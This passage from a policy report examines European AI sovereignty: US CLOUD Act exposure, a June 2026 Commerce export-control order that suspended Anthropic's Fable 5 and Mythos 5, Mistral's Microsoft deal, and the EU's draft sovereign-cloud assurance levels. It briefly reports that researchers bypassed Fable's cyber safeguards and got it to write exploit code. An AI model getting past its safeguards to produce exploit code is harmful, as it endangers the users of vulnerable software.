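The CLOUD Act could apply to Mistral too. It covers any provider under US jurisdiction, which can include a foreign company that does enough business in the US, and Mistral has American customers. But an American court would find it much harder to enforce an order for data that only employees in France can retrieve.

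#### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked about data on French citizens that public bodies entrust to Microsoft through UGAP, the state's central purchasing body. Carniaux said he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass such data to the US government without the explicit agreement of the French authorities.

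He added that it had never happened. He said Microsoft checks whether each request is valid, resists unfounded ones and asks the authorities to go to the customer instead, but has to comply if the request is legally sound. His colleague Pierre Lagarde said that since January 2025 Microsoft's contracts had kept European customers' data inside the EU.

Lagarde's answer is about where the data is, but the senators had asked whose law applies to it. Carniaux's answer is more reassuring, because a warrant needs a specific target and a judge's approval, and very few companies will ever face one. A manufacturer can reasonably accept that risk, but a defence ministry probably can't. The ministry also has to consider American intelligence agencies, which have separate surveillance powers over US providers.

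### Export controls and remote access

Unlike the CLOUD Act, which can expose a customer's data, export controls can stop the service. They restrict what companies may send abroad without a government licence, including software and technical knowledge as well as goods. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

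BIS normally consults the public before it changes the rules. But it can skip that consultation, as Lawfare explained, by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately.

These rules still apply in a French data centre. If Microsoft copied a controlled American model from the US to Mistral's GPUs near Paris, that would be an export. Sending the copy on to Sweden would be a "reexport", and giving it to another company in France could be an "in-country transfer". The letter Anthropic received in June 2026 covered all three.

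### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

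The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

#### Who lost access

The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

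The suspension also affected people who used Claude only through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to check their sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows, any of which might have been sending requests to Fable 5 without users knowing. A European firm could therefore have lost a feature in software from a supplier it didn't think of as an AI company.

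#### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the letter cited. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

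Neither fits the order well. The regulation covers a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to Danes, Canadians and Russians. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

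Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has released the technology to them. The government's best reply is probably that a rival could use enough of those answers to train its own model, a process called distillation. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the US a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

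An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on whether they were lawful.

#### How it ended

The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

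He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that the company made three promises in exchange: it would search for security risks and deal with them, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic also promised officials early access to some future models.

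Microsoft Foundry customers had to wait longer than Anthropic's own customers. When the controls ended, Anthropic gave 1 July as the date for its own services but said only "as quickly as possible" for Foundry and the other clouds.

The model also came back with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. It did so more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had objected to the directive from the start, though it complied the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a commercial model and that other public models could find the same flaws.

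OpenAI was under pressure too. On 26 June it limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Members of Congress had already asked the Commerce Department whether other companies had received such letters or would receive them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### Would a Mistral model have stayed online?

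How much a wider choice of models protects customers depends on who receives the order. It gives them real protection against an order to a single developer. The June letter named two models from one developer, so it did not affect a Mistral model on Azure. A Foundry customer that lost Fable 5 could have switched to Mistral's older Large 3, which was already on Microsoft's platform, if the weaker model was good enough for the task.

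An order to Microsoft would have a different effect, though no such order is known. If BIS told Microsoft that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to large AI models through Azure, Microsoft could not lawfully use the GPUs near Paris to serve a French hospital without one, even though Mistral would still own the GPUs and they would still have electricity.

| Order addressed to | Mistral model on Azure | Microsoft service on Mistral's machines | Open-weight model on a disconnected server |
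|---|---|---|---|
| One American developer, as in June 2026 | Stays online | Stays online unless it uses that developer's model | Stays online |
| Microsoft, for AI services to foreigners | Goes offline | Goes offline | Stays online, but may lose Microsoft's updates and support |
| Nvidia, for sales to Europe | Stays online; expansion slows | Stays online; expansion slows | Stays online until the hardware needs replacing |

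Microsoft has promised European governments that it would fight an order to suspend its cloud, and it would have good arguments, since a French model running in France has a much weaker connection to US export law than Fable 5 does. But Anthropic also thought the order it received was wrong, and a lawsuit takes far longer than 90 minutes. Microsoft would probably have to comply first and argue afterwards, unless its European partners could take over the service in time.

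Of the three, only the disconnected server would keep running despite an order to Microsoft, because the model is already in the building. The law probably favours it as well. Harvard Law Review notes that US export rules exempt software that its developer has published widely, and weights that anyone can download are a good candidate for the exemption. Medium 3.5 is a slightly weaker candidate because its licence does not give large companies the right to copy and share the model.

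A company that relied only on Medium 3.5 would have kept working through June, but with a weaker model than the one its competitors lost for less than three weeks. Most companies would do better to use the strongest model they can get for everyday work and keep a tested open-weight model in reserve for tasks they cannot interrupt.

### Dependence on Microsoft and Nvidia

When the July deal came out, Stanciuc wrote that it revived old questions about sovereignty. The objection is that Mistral, which Europeans hoped would free them from American technology, will now rely on an American customer for much of its income and on an American chip designer for its machines.

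The deal does not meet a standard set by some of Mistral's own supporters. Olivier Sichel, who runs Caisse des Dépôts, one of the first buyers of European Compute Units, said in August that innovating "without relying on foreign actors" was an imperative for Europe. Mistral's contract with Microsoft, worth billions and to be fulfilled with Nvidia's GPUs, relies on two foreign companies.

Brad Smith and Arthur Mensch make a less ambitious claim. Smith argues that American and European technology together can give customers "continuous and assured access", which matters more to a hospital than where each component comes from. Mensch's company, Mistral AI, argued in August that Europe cannot control the AI its industries depend on without assured access to compute, and that only large, long-term commitments will pay for that compute. On this view, Microsoft's money helps to build European data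 centres that would otherwise open later or not at all.

The part of the criticism about dependence on Nvidia is true but has little to do with this agreement. No European company makes a comparable GPU, so Mistral would depend on Nvidia even if it had turned Microsoft down. BIS could restrict that supply. It sent Nvidia "is informed" letters about exports to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), though there is no sign of anything similar for France or Sweden. If BIS did restrict those exports, the GPUs already in Mistral's data centres would keep working, but as of September 2026 about 95% of the gigawatt of capacity Mistral wants by 2030 did not yet exist.

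Mistral's dependence on Microsoft is new, and it is greater than Microsoft's dependence on Mistral. If the US government barred Microsoft from dealing with Mistral, Microsoft would lose a tiny part of its capacity, while Mistral could lose income it needs to repay its loans. Smith and Mensch have a good but partial answer, which is that the GPUs would still be in Europe and belong to Mistral, which could rent them to European customers if it found enough of them. That would have some value for Europe as a whole, but it would not help customers whose Azure service had just stopped.

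### Mistral's own limits on keeping data in Europe

A customer can buy directly from Mistral instead of through Microsoft. Since August 2026, Mistral has let customers of its own platform choose whether their requests run in Europe or the US, but "limited, safeguarded transfers" to sub-processors, the companies that handle data for Mistral, may still take place outside the chosen region.

Many cloud companies have similar exceptions, and most customers can accept them. A public body whose rules forbid any transfer outside the EU cannot, and should ask Mistral which sub-processors it uses, what each one receives and whether the public body can switch them off. Mistral says that most of its customers already run its models in their own data centres or cloud environments. Customers that run the models in their own data centres can avoid the problem altogether.

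### The EU's proposed rules on sovereign cloud

EU law does not yet define a sovereign cloud, so any company can use the label. The European Commission proposed a definition on 3 June 2026 in its draft Cloud and AI Development Act. Nine days later, Anthropic switched off its models. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* says this strengthened the case for the proposal more than any policy paper could have.

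According to the memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of European cloud sales. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission worries about foreign laws that force providers to hand over data and foreign decisions that could interrupt a service.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for a scale of four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. Each EU country would assess which level each of its public services needs. Private banks and manufacturers would not have to follow the scale, though they could use it when choosing a supplier.

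| Level | Main conditions on foreign control | Could Azure's public cloud qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU; equipment and data in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise | Probably |
| 2 | Foreign owner allowed if the provider can show that neither the owner nor a foreign state can read the data or disrupt the service | Doubtful |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission makes an exception; staff must be EU citizens | Only with an exception |
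| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or effective foreign control of its software | No |

Level 2 would be the real test for Microsoft. A provider with an American parent would have to prevent access by the US government, which Carniaux told the Senate under oath he could not guarantee. The provider would also have to show that its parent could not make it enforce foreign sanctions or embargoes that have no basis in European law. Microsoft might argue that customer-held keys and European oversight of its engineers are enough, and the auditors would have to decide.

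Using Mistral's machines would not raise Azure's level on the scale, because Microsoft would still be the provider and Mistral only its subcontractor. A service on French-owned GPUs would be subject to the same tests as one in Microsoft's own data centres. Bleu, the French-owned company that sells Microsoft's cloud services, has a better chance of reaching a higher level. It might reach level 3 because of its owners, but level 4 looks out of reach while Microsoft controls the development of the software.

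Mistral's own cloud is the most likely of these to reach the upper levels. Mistral would have to end any transfers of customer data outside the EU, unless the public body had asked for them, and from level 3 it would need EU citizens in the relevant jobs. Auditors would also examine who controls the company, including its shareholders, its board and any vetoes, and whether anyone could influence its strategy through "commercial links". Microsoft's contract is such a link. An ordinary purchase of capacity should not count as control, but Mistral would have to show the auditors terms that it has not published.

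The criteria do not cover hardware, so a service could reach the highest level while depending entirely on American chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs. The levels would probably not apply to a public body that runs an open-weight model on its own server, because it is not buying a cloud service.

None of this was law as of 18 November 2026, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress. Parliament and the national governments in the Council have to agree on a text, and Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the four levels will be one of the main points of dispute. Members of Parliament want the act to give Europe more control over essential technology and help its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and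 AI infrastructure* (2026).

The proposal has critics on both sides. The technology industry association CCIA calls it discriminatory and warns that it could fragment the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). Kristina Irion and Zuzanna Warso argue that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European providers grow (Irion, 2026, *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*).

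Both could be right. Levels 3 and 4 would exclude most American providers, but only from work that governments decide is sensitive enough to require those levels. If a government puts its tax records at level 3 and nearly everything else at level 1, Microsoft could keep selling that government Mistral's models through Azure much as it does now.
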